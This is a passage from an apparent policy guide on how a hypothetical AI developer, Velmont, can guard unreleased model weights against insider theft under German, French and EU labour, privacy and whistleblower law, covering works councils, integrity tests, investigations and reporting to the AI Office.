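Night work, travel, trade union activity and resignation should never trigger a review. Many thefts happen around the time someone resigns, so Velmont can instead end access to the weights for everyone who gives notice, as soon as they have handed over their work.

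When one of the listed events occurs, the system blocks the transfer if it still can. An analyst then looks for an innocent explanation, such as a broken approval tool. If the analyst finds none, the head of security and a lawyer from outside the security team must both agree before anyone links the code to a name. They should normally put the facts to the employee the same day, and only they can suspend her access while they check her answer. If her answer resolves the matter, they should confirm that in writing and tell her when Velmont will delete the file.

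Each year, Velmont should tell all staff how many reviews it opened, what triggered them and how many found wrongdoing. If a trigger has turned up only cases where staff forgot a task number, Velmont should change it.

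## Reaching agreement with works councils

Suppose that 350 of Velmont's 600 staff work in Munich, 150 in Paris and 100 in Dublin. In Munich, Velmont must agree with the works council on how it will use the access logs, copy alerts and detection software it has chosen before it installs them.

### Information, consultation and co-determination

If representatives have a right to information, the employer must tell them its plans early enough and in enough detail for them to form a view. If they have a right to consultation, the employer must also discuss their opinion with them before deciding, but may then go against their advice. Only a right to co-determination lets them hold up the decision.

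These rights have little effect once a tool is running, because a company that has paid for a product and trained its analysts is unlikely to choose another. Courts cannot always repair the damage either. In the Bundesarbeitsgericht's *1 ABR 31/19* (2021), an airport operator had passed employees' emails to an auditing firm and a law firm during an internal investigation, and the works council wanted the firms to destroy them. The court held that when an employer ignores a works council's co-determination right, the council can make the employer end the unlawful situation but not undo its consequences.

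Velmont also has a security reason to wait, because a court could order it to switch off a tool its analysts had come to rely on. Covington's *Works council rights in AI implementation projects* (2026) advises companies in Germany to clarify the council's role early, because the council's rights can significantly affect a project's timetable. Velmont should schedule the talks before it signs a contract with a supplier.

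### Sorting the measures under German law

The table lists Velmont's measures by section of Germany's *Works Constitution Act* (2001), using the Federal Ministry of Justice's official English text.

| Insider measure | Section | What Velmont needs |
|---|---|---|
| New access procedures, such as the two-person rule | 90 | Consultation |
| Access logs, copy alerts and detection software | 87(1) no. 6 | Agreement |
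| Test phishing emails that record who clicks | 87(1) no. 6 | Agreement |
| Standard questions about outside interests and governments | 94 | Agreement |
| Rules on which findings bar someone from a weights post | 95 | Agreement |
| Hiring for a weights post or transferring a colleague into one | 99 | Consent, which the council may refuse only on listed grounds |
| Training on insider risk | 98, if it counts as vocational training | Agreement on how to run it |
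| Checking a passport in person | 80 | Information |

Section 87(1) no. 6 covers "technical devices designed to monitor the behaviour or performance of the employees". Despite the word "designed", the courts ask only whether the device is objectively capable of monitoring, not whether the employer intends to use it that way. In *1 ABR 16/23* (2024), the Bundesarbeitsgericht held that headsets a clothing retailer had given its shop staff were subject to co-determination because supervisors could listen to the conversations and recognise the speakers, even though the headsets recorded nothing.

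The technical data from the headsets would not alone have required the council's agreement, because staff took headsets from a shared pool and nobody recorded who had which one. Velmont's access log replaces names with codes, but the company can link each code to a person, so the log needs the council's agreement.

The shop's council still lost the case, because the retailer ran the headsets centrally, so the right belonged to its central works council. The Bundesarbeitsgericht had reached the same result for company-wide use of Microsoft Office 365 in *Technische Überwachungseinrichtung* (2022). Velmont has only one German office, but if it opened another and ran the same software centrally in both, it would probably have to negotiate with a central works council.

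Some software falls outside the rule. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #17* (2024) describes a Hamburg case in which an employer told staff to use ChatGPT through their private accounts. The labour court found no right of co-determination, because the employer received no data on who used it or when. Velmont could not avoid talks with its works council by leaving its logs with an outside supplier, since it would need to see them to detect theft.

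Section 87 does not apply where legislation already prescribes the matter. Velmont might cite its cybersecurity duty under the AI Act, but neither that duty nor the Code requires any particular tool, so the council keeps its right of co-determination.

Employers have long objected to the broad reading of no. 6. The law firm Luther complains that some councils obstruct projects purely to exercise their rights. The digital-industry association Bitkom has asked the German parliament to limit co-determination to cases where the employer actually uses data to monitor staff. The metalworkers' union IG Metall takes the opposite position in *We must rule out performance and behavioral monitoring*. Bitkom's change would help companies introducing ordinary office software, but it would do little for Velmont, which intends to monitor how staff handle the weights.

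Under section 95, Velmont needs the council's approval for any selection criteria it writes. The council could demand such criteria only if the Munich office had more than 500 employees. Under section 99, Velmont must notify the council and obtain its consent before hiring Marta. The council has one week to refuse in writing, for instance because hiring her would breach agreed selection criteria. If it does not respond within that week, it counts as having consented. If it refuses, Velmont can ask the labour court to decide. Taking an existing engineer off work with model weights may also need consent, because the act treats a move to another work area for more than a month as a transfer.

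The act does not apply to executives with powers such as hiring and dismissing staff on their own authority. The Code counts senior management among possible insiders, so Velmont needs separate rules for these executives.

### The ruling on terrorist lists

Automatically checking employees' names against EU terrorist lists needs no agreement under no. 6. The Bundesarbeitsgericht's *Mitbestimmung bei automatisiertem Namensabgleich* (2017), case 1 ABR 32/16, concerned a company whose software did this every month when it paid salaries, because EU law forbids giving listed people money. If the software found a full or partial match, the personnel department compared the details by hand. If the first and last names matched completely, it would stop the person's pay and inform the authorities.

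The central works council argued that even a name match revealed something about behaviour and could harm the employee. The court accepted that the software produced new information about each person, but it defined behaviour as something a person deliberately does or fails to do. A match showed only that an employee shared a name with someone on the list. This was true even if the match could harm the employee or lead to enquiries that might reveal what the employee had done.

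Velmont could therefore probably automate a sanctions check, or a test of whether a passport is genuine, without the council's agreement under no. 6. A program that searched an employee's posts, travel or business activities would be different, because it would itself produce information about conduct. The ruling does not affect the council's rights over questionnaires and selection rules, or decide whether a check complies with the GDPR.

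### When talks fail

If Velmont and the council cannot agree on monitoring, either can take the dispute to a conciliation board. Each side appoints the same number of members, and together they choose an independent chair. If they cannot agree on a chair, the labour court appoints one.

Suppose each side sends two members to the board, and they split evenly in the first vote, which excludes the chair. They then resume discussion and vote again with the chair, who will usually decide the outcome. The board must take account of the interests of both the company and the staff. Its decision takes the place of an agreement between the two sides. Either side has two weeks to ask the labour court to overturn it on the ground that the board exceeded its powers.

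The council therefore has no permanent veto, but both sides have reasons to settle. Velmont pays for the board, including its chair and any outside members, and the chair might let it keep logs for only a month. The council risks a chair who accepts most of Velmont's security case.

### What a works agreement cannot legalise

In *MK v K GmbH* (2024), case C-65/23, the Court of Justice of the European Union rejected the broadest version of the view that a works agreement is a legal basis for using staff data. Many German employers once took that view because section 26(4) of the Federal Data Protection Act permits processing under collective agreements.

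The claimant chaired his company's works council. In 2017 the company's parent group was introducing Workday, a cloud-based personnel system, and wanted to test it with real data. Under an agreement with the council, the company could transfer certain details, including names, start dates and work contact details, to the parent's server in the United States. The company also transferred salary details, private addresses, tax numbers, nationality and marital status. The claimant sought damages, arguing that invented data would have been enough for a test and that the company had exceeded the agreement anyway.

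The German court asked whether processing under a works agreement must satisfy the GDPR's general rules as well as Article 88(2), which requires safeguards for workers. It also asked whether judges should defer to the employer and works council on what processing is necessary. The Court of Justice held that the general rules on necessity, legal basis and sensitive data still apply. It accepted that employers and councils usually know their workplace well, but held that they may not compromise on privacy for economic or practical reasons. National courts must review such an agreement in full and disregard any term that breaches the GDPR.

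When the case returned to Germany, the claimant stopped disputing the transfers that the agreement allowed, according to FGvW's *Employee's claim for damages due to employer's data protection violation*. The Federal Labour Court therefore never reviewed the agreement. For the transfers that went beyond it, the court awarded him €200 of the €3,000 he had claimed, and it ordered him to pay 14/15 of the costs of the appeals (*8 AZR 209/21*). Under the court's guiding principles, printed in Betriebs-Berater (2025), employers may use real data for testing only where dummy data is not enough. If an agreement lists the permitted data exhaustively, a court will not normally regard any further transfer as necessary.

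Velmont should therefore record a legal basis and a reason for every item it wants to collect, even if the council has no objection. It cannot trade extra home-working days for permission to keep logs twice as long. The council's agreement also cannot make behaviour analytics lawful if they fail the necessity test, and a conciliation board's decision presumably has the same limits.

CMS notes that co-determination does not cover data protection as such, citing a December 2024 ruling by the regional labour court in Hesse. The council can still negotiate over how a monitoring tool works, and its general duties include checking that the employer obeys laws that protect staff.

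### France, the Netherlands, Italy and Ireland

In France, a company with at least 50 employees must inform and consult its social and economic committee before deciding to introduce any means of monitoring staff. It must also inform the committee before using new recruitment methods. The committee normally has one month to give an opinion, or two if it appoints an expert. If it gives no opinion in that time, it is treated as having given a negative one. Velmont may proceed even if the opinion is negative.

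The employer may not start before the consultation ends and call the first months a pilot. In February 2025 a court in Nanterre ordered a company to suspend new AI applications until the consultation had ended. The company had described their use as an experiment, but the court considered that deployment had already begun.

Dutch councils have rights closer to those in Germany. Article 27 of the Works Councils Act requires the council's consent to rules on personal data, on systems suitable for monitoring attendance, behaviour or performance, and on recruitment policy. If the council refuses, the employer can ask a court for permission. The court grants it only if the refusal was unreasonable or if weighty organisational, economic or social reasons require the employer's decision. If the employer goes ahead without the council's consent or the court's permission, the council has a month to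 declare the decision void.

In Italy, Article 4 of the Workers' Statute lets employers use equipment that could monitor workers remotely only if it serves organisational or production needs, safety at work or the protection of company assets. Velmont's copy alerts fit the last purpose well. The employer must also reach an agreement with union representatives or, failing that, get authorisation from the labour inspectorate. Tools that employees need for their work are exempt, but software that monitors those tools may not be.

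Austrian law turns on human dignity. Monitoring systems that affect it are illegal without a works agreement, according to Eurofound's *Austria* (2023).

Irish employees have much weaker rights. A company with at least 50 employees must set up information and consultation arrangements if at least 10% of its workforce, and no fewer than 15 people, ask for them. In Velmont's Dublin office, 15 of the 100 staff would have to ask, and even then they could not block the software.

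### A works agreement for Munich

The agreement below would cover the monitoring and vetting of Velmont's Munich staff. The last two columns show what each side is likely to want beyond the proposed term.

| Clause | Proposed term | Velmont | Works council |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Purpose | Preventing theft and sabotage of unreleased weights | Any security purpose | An express ban on use for appraisals or pay |
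| 2. People | Munich staff on the access list, with lighter rules for others | Freedom to add names | A cap on numbers |
| 3. Systems | An annex for each tool listing its data, readers and deletion dates | Automatic updates | Approval of every change |
| 4. Questions | Exact wording of the vetting questions | Room for follow-ups | No penalty for skipping the voluntary question |
| 5. Access decisions | Written criteria, a human decision and a right to respond | Removal while in doubt | Equivalent work at the same pay |
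| 6. Named reviews | Only the five listed events can trigger one | An open-ended sixth trigger | A council member present when anyone reveals a name |
| 7. Emergencies | Velmont may act first, then inform the council at once | A broad definition | A short time limit |
| 8. Misused data | No discipline based on data collected in breach of the agreement | An exception for serious crimes | No exception |
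| 9. Clearing people | Written confirmation and deletion of the file | A brief record of the review | A correction to everyone who heard the suspicion |
| 10. Other offices | Paris and Dublin see only the result of a check | One shared security team | Storage only in Munich |
| 11. Oversight | Yearly figures and inspections with an expert | Reports only | Access to the system at any time |
| 12. Duration | Two years, with a review after one | A longer term | A short trial |

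Clause 3 will probably take the longest. FORBA's *Betriebsvereinbarung zu Microsoft 365* (2022), an Austrian template, also uses annexes to record why each component handles personal data, so the parties can change one annex without renegotiating the rest. Security software needs frequent updates, and a week's delay could leave a known flaw unfixed. Velmont could immediately install any update that collects no new data and gives no one else access to the data, and keep any new monitoring function switched off until the council approves it.

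For clause 7, Velmont can borrow from the airport operator's agreement, which the Bundesarbeitsgericht quoted in its 2021 ruling. That agreement banned monitoring of behaviour and performance unless a separate agreement allowed it, but let the company respond immediately to a security threat and inform the council afterwards without delay. Velmont should limit emergency action to blocking a transfer and preserving evidence, because neither requires anyone to read an employee's messages. It could promise to tell the council within 24 hours.

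Having a council member present under clause 6 would guard against abuse, but one more person would learn that the engineer was under suspicion. A better compromise is to tell the council that a review has begun, without naming the engineer, and to let the engineer decide whether to bring a council member to the interview.

Clause 8 would restrain Velmont's managers more than it would restrain the courts. In 2023 the Federal Labour Court held that an employer and a works council cannot agree to ban evidence from court proceedings. The clause is still worth having, because most disciplinary measures never reach a judge.

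Clause 9 is based on a review by the union-linked Hans-Böckler-Stiftung of five works agreements on staff screening. The foundation wants such agreements to prevent hasty suspicion and help innocent people restore their reputations. Velmont should accept the council's demand for a correction, because deleting a file does not change what colleagues believe about the person.

On matters where a conciliation board could impose terms, clause 12 keeps the old terms in force after the agreement ends, until the parties replace them. Velmont could keep its logs running, and staff would keep their protections.

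### When the council asks for security details

The council can demand the documents it needs for its work, and the act treats an outside expert as necessary when the council assesses an AI system. Velmont may worry that a list of alerts would help a thief avoid triggering them.

Council members and their experts must not disclose trade secrets that the employer has expressly declared confidential, even after the members leave office. Breaching this duty can be a crime. Velmont should therefore clearly mark sensitive papers as confidential instead of refusing to show them. It can let members and their expert read the papers in a secure room, without taking copies.

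The council has to know what each tool records, who reads the results and how often innocent people trigger an alert. It does not need encryption keys or details of unfixed security flaws. The council cannot judge the number of false alarms without knowing exactly how much outgoing data triggers an alert, but a thief who knew that figure could stay just below it. Velmont should show the council the figure in the secure room and keep it out of the works agreement, which the employer must display where staff can see it.

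Employees' names need more protection than monitoring settings. In the airport case, the Bundesarbeitsgericht refused to give the council the names of employees whose emails the company had searched, because the council did not need them to check compliance with the law. Under section 79a, the employer is also legally responsible for personal data that the council handles, so giving the council fewer names protects both the employer and the council.

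Velmont should not make council members pass a background check before they can negotiate. Staff elected them, and management could use a check to exclude members it would rather not negotiate with. If a member also works with the model weights, the ordinary rules for that post apply.

### Offices without a council

Several large developers already deal with staff representatives in Europe. Microsoft and many Amazon warehouses have works councils in Germany, and a French company of Mistral's size must hold elections for a social and economic committee. In April 2025, press reports said about 300 of Google DeepMind's London staff were trying to join the Communication Workers Union, partly over military uses of AI. Published works agreements mostly concern ordinary office software, so Velmont would have to adapt their terms to model weights.

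In Germany, employees can elect a works council in any establishment with at least five permanent staff, but they don't have to. If Velmont's Munich office had no council, the company could introduce its tools without an agreement, though the GDPR and the limits on hiring questions would still apply. Three employees or a union could start an election at any time. A new council could then demand talks about software already in use, because section 87 covers the use of monitoring devices as well as their introduction.

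Velmont should therefore keep the records it would need for negotiations even in an office without a council. In Dublin, it could invite staff to elect a few people to comment on the impact assessment. It should also adopt the Munich rules on deletion, purpose and named reviews as written policy there, since engineers in Dublin need the same protection from false suspicion.

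## Testing integrity, hearing reports and investigating suspicion

Once its rules are in place, Velmont has to find out whether staff follow them and decide what to do when someone appears to have broken them.

### Integrity tests

The Code calls for "periodic personnel integrity testing" without defining it. In security work, integrity testing covers everything from an announced exercise to a fake bribe. RAND's guide to protecting model weights also recommends testing employees' integrity.

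| Test | What happens | Could Velmont defend it? |
|---|---|---|
| Announced exercise | Staff know that a colleague will request an export on Thursday without the second approval | Yes |
| Unannounced rule test | On an ordinary day, an engineer asks a colleague to approve access without a task number | Yes, if staff know that such tests happen and Velmont picks people at random |
| Outside approach | A fake recruiter contacts an engineer at work and asks about a confidential project | Perhaps, if the tester offers no money and avoids private accounts |
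| Staged bribe | A fake buyer offers an engineer money for a copy of the weights | No, unless facts already point to that engineer |

The tests are meant to prove that the insider protections work. Velmont can do this without judging anyone's character, for instance by checking whether approvers refuse an incomplete request, and it needs only the results for the whole group.

With 30 people, those results are weak evidence. If approvers refuse ten out of ten improper requests, the true failure rate could still be as high as 26% at 95% confidence. After 30 refusals in a row, the upper limit is about 10%. Velmont would gain more by making the system reject incomplete requests automatically.

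German courts have accepted some secret tests. In a 1999 case (2 AZR 743/98), an employer put extra change in a saleswoman's till to see whether she would hand over the surplus, and dismissed her when she did not record it. According to the trade magazine SBZ, the test was lawful and did not need the works council's consent because the employer had used no technical aids. The saleswoman still won, because the employer could not prove that it had added the money.

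Proof was also the problem in the Landesarbeitsgericht München's *11 Sa 872/13* (2014). Test shoppers at a motorway café reported that a cashier had put two customers' money in the till but rung up only one sale, and had later pocketed cash lying on top of it. The café dismissed a woman who had worked there since 2002. The testers had described someone with glasses, but she said she wore none, and the café did not dispute this. The café also could not show that the cash was its own rather than a tip. The court held that even if she had failed to ring up a sale, the café should have warned her before dismissing her. It did not have to decide whether the testers' evidence was admissible.

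Velmont should write down the set-up of each test beforehand, have a second person witness the test, and respond to a failure with retraining. Unlike the saleswoman's employer, Velmont will usually need agreement from its works council in Munich, because its tests run on technical systems.

French law is stricter about traps. Article L1222-4 of the Labour Code forbids collecting personal information about employees by a method that the employer has not told them about. In 2012 the Cour de cassation, France's highest court for employment disputes, held that the postal service had used an unlawful stratagem by planting letters that released ink when a worker opened them. Velmont should tell all staff which kinds of test it runs, who sees the results and when it deletes them, but not the dates of the tests.

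The result of a staged bribe would be hard to interpret, although security officers could argue that only such a test shows whether an engineer can resist money, which a foreign intelligence service might well offer. A spy who already has a sponsor can refuse the bribe and report it to look loyal, and an honest engineer might play along to find out who is offering it. Turning down €10,000 would also prove little, because a realistic price for Velmont's newest model would be millions of euros.

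A staged bribe would also be hard to defend in court. According to course notes from Universität Göttingen on a 2019 ruling, employees may expect their employer not to take highly intrusive measures without a fact-based suspicion of a crime or serious breach of duty. Milder checks may be lawful without such a suspicion. If Velmont has facts pointing to an engineer, it should take them to the police, who have legal powers for undercover work that an employer lacks.

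### Training staff to recognise and report insiders

Velmont should use the training that the Code calls for to teach staff to report events, such as a colleague asking to borrow a login, someone trying to switch off logging, or a stranger offering consultancy fees for details of a training run. If the training listed debts, low mood or foreign relatives as warning signs, staff would start reporting colleagues for their personal circumstances.

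The Code's definition of insider threats includes accidental leaks, so the training should also cover people's own mistakes. An engineer who has sent a file to the wrong place will report it sooner if she does not expect punishment.

A colleague's report is personal data about both the reporter and the accused. Velmont must usually tell the accused about the report within a month, but it may wait longer if telling her would seriously impair the investigation. It should keep the reporter's name confidential where possible, while giving the accused enough detail to answer.

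Staff also need a separate way to report the company itself. The EU's Whistleblower Directive (2019) requires companies with at least 50 workers to have an internal reporting channel, acknowledge reports within seven days and give feedback within three months. Velmont should assign these reports to someone outside the security team. If they went to its head of security, a researcher who thought the company was hiding a security failure would have to complain to the person responsible for it.

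### When a leak is a protected disclosure

Sending confidential test results to a regulator may trigger the same alert as sending them to a competitor. Before treating a researcher as an insider threat, Velmont has to ask what they disclosed, to whom and why.

The Whistleblower Directive protects people who report breaches of certain EU laws. Since 2 August 2026, Article 87 of the AI Act has extended that protection to reports of infringements of the Act. Whistleblowers need reasonable grounds to believe the information is true, but they are protected even if they turn out to be wrong, and their motive does not matter. They can report within the company or go straight to a competent authority, such as the AI Office. They may publish the information only in narrower circumstances, for instance if an authority did not respond properly and in time to an earlier report, or if the public faces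 imminent danger.

A report that meets these conditions is lawful even if it contains trade secrets, provided the person reasonably believed that disclosing them was necessary to reveal the breach. Someone is very unlikely to need to hand over a complete set of weights to show that Velmont skipped a safety test. If Velmont dismisses a person who made a protected report, the law presumes retaliation, and Velmont must prove that it had another, justified reason.

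Under the Trade Secrets Directive (2016), courts must reject a trade-secrets claim against someone who revealed misconduct, wrongdoing or illegal activity in order to protect the general public interest, regardless of who received the information. This exception covers only claims under the directive and does not by itself stop an employer from dismissing the person.

Measure 8.3 of the Code addresses a different gap, where a researcher believes that a model is dangerous but the company has broken no law. Samwald and colleagues list several signs of a healthy risk culture, including non-retaliation against people who report systemic risks to competent authorities, internal reporting channels that staff use, and yearly reminders of the whistleblower policy. Because Measure 8.3 gives these only as examples in a voluntary code, a dismissed researcher could not easily sue on them. Velmont can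 give staff an enforceable right by writing non-retaliation into their contracts.

### The OpenAI dismissals

OpenAI's dismissal of three safety staff shows how much can depend on who receives the information. *OpenAI cuts ties with three staff over sensitive information* (Constantin, 1 October 2026) reported that two safety researchers and a research programme manager had left the company. An unnamed source alleged that they had given company information, including details of how OpenAI's systems are built, to an outside group that tests AI models. OpenAI said its investigation had confirmed that the three mishandled sensitive information outside its procedures.

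The three researchers dispute this account and accuse OpenAI of putting its interests before safety, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). One of them, Tomek Korbak, said he was told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, the evaluation organisation, but he said that talking to METR was the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that what the company had said about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety. OpenAI says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

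If something similar happened in Velmont's Munich office, a court would first ask what the researchers were allowed to share. If briefing the evaluator was part of their job and Velmont had set no clear limits, the dismissals would probably be invalid even without whistleblower protection. If they had ignored written instructions, they would have breached their duties, but Velmont would still have to show why a warning was not enough.

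Whistleblower law would matter if the researchers had revealed an infringement, such as a risk assessment that omitted a dangerous result. Even then, the disclosure would probably fall outside the directive, unless Velmont had appointed the evaluator to run its internal reporting channel. An outside evaluator is not a competent authority, and telling one organisation in confidence does not make information public. If the researchers had also reported the infringement to the AI Office, Velmont would have to prove that it did not dismiss them because of that report.

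They might also rely on freedom of expression. In *Halet v. Luxembourg* (2023), the European Court of Human Rights ruled in favour of an accounting-firm employee whom Luxembourg had fined for giving tax documents to a journalist. The Court weighed the public interest in the information against the harm to the employer, and considered the available reporting channels, the employee's good faith, the authenticity of the documents and the severity of the penalty. A German court could consider similar factors.

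Velmont can prevent much of this uncertainty by agreeing in writing with each evaluator what its staff may share and who can approve sharing more. An employee should be able to appeal a refusal to someone outside research management.

### The first hours after an alert

Suppose Velmont's system blocks an attempt from Marta's login, at 23:40 on a Tuesday, to copy 40 gigabytes of weights to an unregistered device. The analyst finds no innocent explanation, so the head of security and the outside lawyer agree to identify her.

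They first write down what happened and what else could explain it, such as someone stealing Marta's login or an AI agent acting under it. Section 26 of Germany's Federal Data Protection Act requires documented facts before an employer uses personal data to investigate a suspected crime. The Bundesarbeitsgericht's *2 AZR 395/15* (2016), which interpreted an earlier version of that rule, held that a simple initial suspicion was enough, but vague hints and guesses were not. The blocked transfer probably meets that standard, while a colleague's feeling that Marta has seemed distant would not. Since section 26 may breach EU law, Velmont should also record its legitimate interest in the investigation.

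Velmont then suspends Marta's access to the weights the same night, including access by any agents running under her login. Investigating first would risk an irreversible loss. The suspension would also stop an outsider who had hijacked her account, so Velmont can truthfully tell her that it is not an accusation. She should keep her pay and, if possible, work on something else, because sending her home would do more damage to her reputation.

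Someone who does not administer the access system then copies the relevant log entries and records a digital fingerprint of the copy, so that a court can check whether it has been altered. This has to happen quickly because Velmont deletes its workstation logs after 90 days. Velmont should copy only entries from the period that could explain the transfer, not everything it holds on Marta.

If weights may have left the company, the Code (Samwald et al.) gives a Signatory five days from learning of its model's involvement to send the AI Office an initial report. This deadline applies to serious cybersecurity breaches, including theft of weights. The report may leave out information that other EU law protects, so Velmont need not name Marta. The Code also calls for Signatories to keep incident documentation for at least five years, subject to EU law. Velmont can keep the technical record that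 long without her name in it.

### Covert measures

Some investigators would rather leave a suspect's access in place and watch what she does. The German keylogger ruling, 2 AZR 681/16 of 27 July 2017, limits how they can do this. In that case, a company had told its staff it would record internet traffic and the use of its systems. Its software captured every keystroke and took regular screenshots, although the company had no specific suspicion against anyone (Global Compliance News, 2017). The company used the results to dismiss a web developer for excessive private internet use.

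Germany's Federal Labour Court (Bundesarbeitsgericht) held that an employer may not covertly monitor an employee with a keylogger unless concrete facts support a suspicion that the employee has committed a crime or another serious breach of duty (*Überwachung mittels Keylogger*, 2017). The company also could not use the keylogger evidence to defend its dismissal of the employee (Schreiner, *Evidence from long-term keylogger surveillance cannot be used in a dismissal lawsuit*, 2018). Telling staff in general terms that they are monitored therefore does not justify recording everything.

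An employer can do more when it has a concrete suspicion. In *2 AZR 597/16* (2017), Germany's Federal Labour Court (Bundesarbeitsgericht) accepted that covert surveillance by a detective can be lawful when facts point to a serious breach of duty, even if the breach is not a crime.

The European Court of Human Rights has also accepted hidden cameras in some circumstances. In *López Ribalda v. Spain* (2019), a supermarket had been losing stock for several months, including about €25,000 worth in the last month. The manager told staff about visible cameras at the exits but not about others hidden at the tills. After ten days of filming, the company dismissed 14 people. The Grand Chamber held by 14 votes to 3 that the Spanish courts had not violated the right to private life by accepting the hidden filming. The slightest suspicion would not have been enough to justify it, but the court relied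 on reasonable suspicion of serious misconduct, the size of the losses and signs that several employees were acting together.

Velmont has less to gain from secrecy than the supermarket did. The supermarket could accept losing a few more goods while it filmed, but Velmont must cut off access at once, which alerts the suspect. It can instead examine Marta's work files openly. Mondaq's *Search Of A Company Computer By The Employer* reports that a 2019 German ruling allows this even without a suspicion based on facts, if the employer leaves out files marked private.

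Covert measures make more sense if Velmont suspects that several people are working together to leak documents. It should then limit the surveillance to the systems the suspects use, set an end date and tell them afterwards. In Munich, Velmont needs the works council's agreement for hidden technical devices as well as visible ones. It should go to the police for anything beyond its own systems, such as a private phone.

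### Using unlawfully gathered evidence

An employer that breaks privacy law during an investigation does not necessarily lose its evidence. German labour courts weigh the employer's interest in proving its case against the employee's right to privacy. They excluded the keylogger data, but the Bundesarbeitsgericht's *2 AZR 51/02* allowed footage from a camera hidden above a shop till because the employer had a concrete suspicion of embezzlement. In a later case about alleged working-time fraud, the Bundesarbeitsgericht (2023) set aside a judgment that had favoured the employee. Taxi Times reports that the lower courts had refused to consider video recordings, and summarises the ruling as meaning that data protection does not protect wrongdoing.

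French courts used to exclude evidence that an employer had obtained by unfair means. On 22 December 2023 the full court of the Cour de cassation abandoned that rule in a case about a salesman whose employer had secretly recorded meetings with him. A judge may now admit such evidence if it is indispensable to prove the case and the intrusion is strictly proportionate to that aim. An employer with a lawful way to prove the same fact will therefore struggle to use a secret recording. In a second case that day, the court held that an employer could not discipline someone for a private Facebook conversation that breached no duty under the employment contract, so admissible evidence may still not justify a dismissal.

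The EU's Court of Justice considered the GDPR's role in *NTH Haustechnik* (C-484/24), decided on 18 June 2026. A German heating company had accessed a former employee's private eBay account to show that she had sold its goods. ACA-Europe's *Monthly Case Law Digest June 2026* (2026) reports that neither the GDPR nor the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights prevents a court from using evidence that a party obtained in breach of privacy law. National law determines whether the evidence is admissible, and the court must limit whose personal data it discloses. German courts can therefore probably still use the German constitution to exclude evidence like the keylogger data.

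Article 17(3)(e) GDPR lets a company refuse to erase data that it needs for legal claims, but the Court held in the same ruling that this exception is not itself a legal basis for keeping the data. Velmont therefore needs a ground in Article 6 to keep Marta's logs for a possible lawsuit, most likely its legitimate interest in bringing or defending a claim. The Bundesarbeitsgericht had previously treated the exception as a legal basis, according to datenrecht.ch.

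An investigation can be unlawful even if the employer wins in court. ICTRecht's *Privacy Case Law Blog* (2026) points out that a party that gathered evidence illegally can still face GDPR fines and claims for damages. Velmont could prove that an engineer stole its weights and still have to compensate her for searching her private email.

### When nothing is proved

Velmont should put the evidence to Marta before deciding anything further, and show her the log entries rather than describe them. In the case of the camera above the till, the employer played several recordings to the employee with two works council members present. Marta should have time to prepare and may bring someone with her. If she says an agent was moving test data, a second analyst should check this.

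The investigation may still end without an answer. The evidence that Velmont needs depends on what it wants to do next:

| Response | What Velmont needs |
|---|---|
| Suspend access for a few days | An unexplained event on the agreed list |
| Withdraw access | A specific risk that remains after she has answered, judged by written criteria |
| Transfer her to other work | The same, a contract that allows it and, in Munich, usually the works council's consent |
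| Give a warning | Proof that she broke a rule |
| Dismiss her | Proof of a serious breach or, in Germany, a strong suspicion of one that Velmont has done everything reasonable to resolve |

Germany is unusual in allowing dismissal on suspicion. The employer needs objective facts that make a serious breach highly likely and destroy the trust that the job requires. It must also hear the employee first, normally within a week. To dismiss without notice, it must act within two weeks of learning the decisive facts. The ArbG Würzburg confirmed in *4 Ca 65/20* (2020) that the employer has to prove the facts behind the suspicion. According to the Bundesarbeitsgericht (2019), an employer can also dismiss with notice on suspicion. In that dispute, four earlier dismissals had failed because the employer lacked the consent of the office that protects severely disabled workers or had not properly consulted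 the works council.

French law gives the employee the benefit of any remaining doubt, so Velmont could not dismiss Hugo merely because it no longer trusted him. It must also invite him to an interview before dismissing him and start disciplinary proceedings within two months of learning the facts. An Irish employer needs a reasonable belief, based on a fair investigation, that the employee committed the theft, but it does not need proof beyond doubt. Aoife must know the allegations and have a real chance to answer them.

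Withdrawing access is easier to justify than dismissal because it is reversible and directly protects the weights. It can still damage a researcher's career, especially if colleagues guess the reason. An adverse background check alone should not be enough to justify withdrawing access. If Velmont cannot confirm two years of Marta's work history, it should ask for other evidence before deciding that the gap is a risk. If it moves her, it should keep her pay and grade the same, give her the reasons in writing and review the decision after three months. If an engineer loses access because someone is threatening her family, Velmont should record that she has done nothing wrong.

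Velmont must also keep an unproved suspicion from affecting Marta's later promotions. *Darashev* (C-312/24), which the Court of Justice decided on 4 June 2026, concerned a Bulgarian police officer who was arrested in 2016 over a robbery. The victims did not recognise him and prosecutors never charged him, but his employer kept his status as a suspect in his personnel file and repeatedly refused to promote him. The Court held that this information was criminal-offence data even though nobody had proved an offence. A clear and proportionate national law could justify keeping it, but ICTRecht notes that the need to do so is not self-evident once an investigation has stopped without incriminating evidence. Velmont cannot rely on a law like the one governing Bulgarian police files. If it clears Marta, it should delete the accusation and restore her access, and the managers who decide on her next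 promotion should not learn that there was a review.

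## Justifying the chosen measures to the AI Office

Velmont now has to convince the AI Office that its checks and controls protect the weights. The Office has already begun asking other developers about such protections. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, with extra questions on Article 55 for providers of models with systemic risk. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said one aim was to learn how developers stop people or AI from stealing a model. A company that ignores a request can receive a second, and risks a fine if it ignores that too.

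The European Commission has promised to focus its enforcement against Signatories on whether they adhere to the Code. Velmont can show that it does mainly through its Model Report.

### What the Model Report must contain

Under Measure 7.3, point 3, Samwald and colleagues ask for four things:

- the Security Goal
- all the security measures in place
- how those measures meet the goal, and how far they align with international standards or guidance such as RAND's
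- for each departure from a listed measure, why the alternative achieves the same objective.

If Velmont writes only "insider threats" in its Security Goal, nobody can judge whether its measures are sufficient. Velmont could promise to stop anyone with authorised access who acts alone, including someone working for a foreign state. The AI Office could then check whether each measure would help stop such a person.

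Velmont's access list of 30 is within RAND's limit of 50, but Velmont does not follow RAND's advice to vet all staff and repeat the screening every six months. Velmont should state this in its comparison with RAND and explain that European privacy law makes both practices hard to justify.

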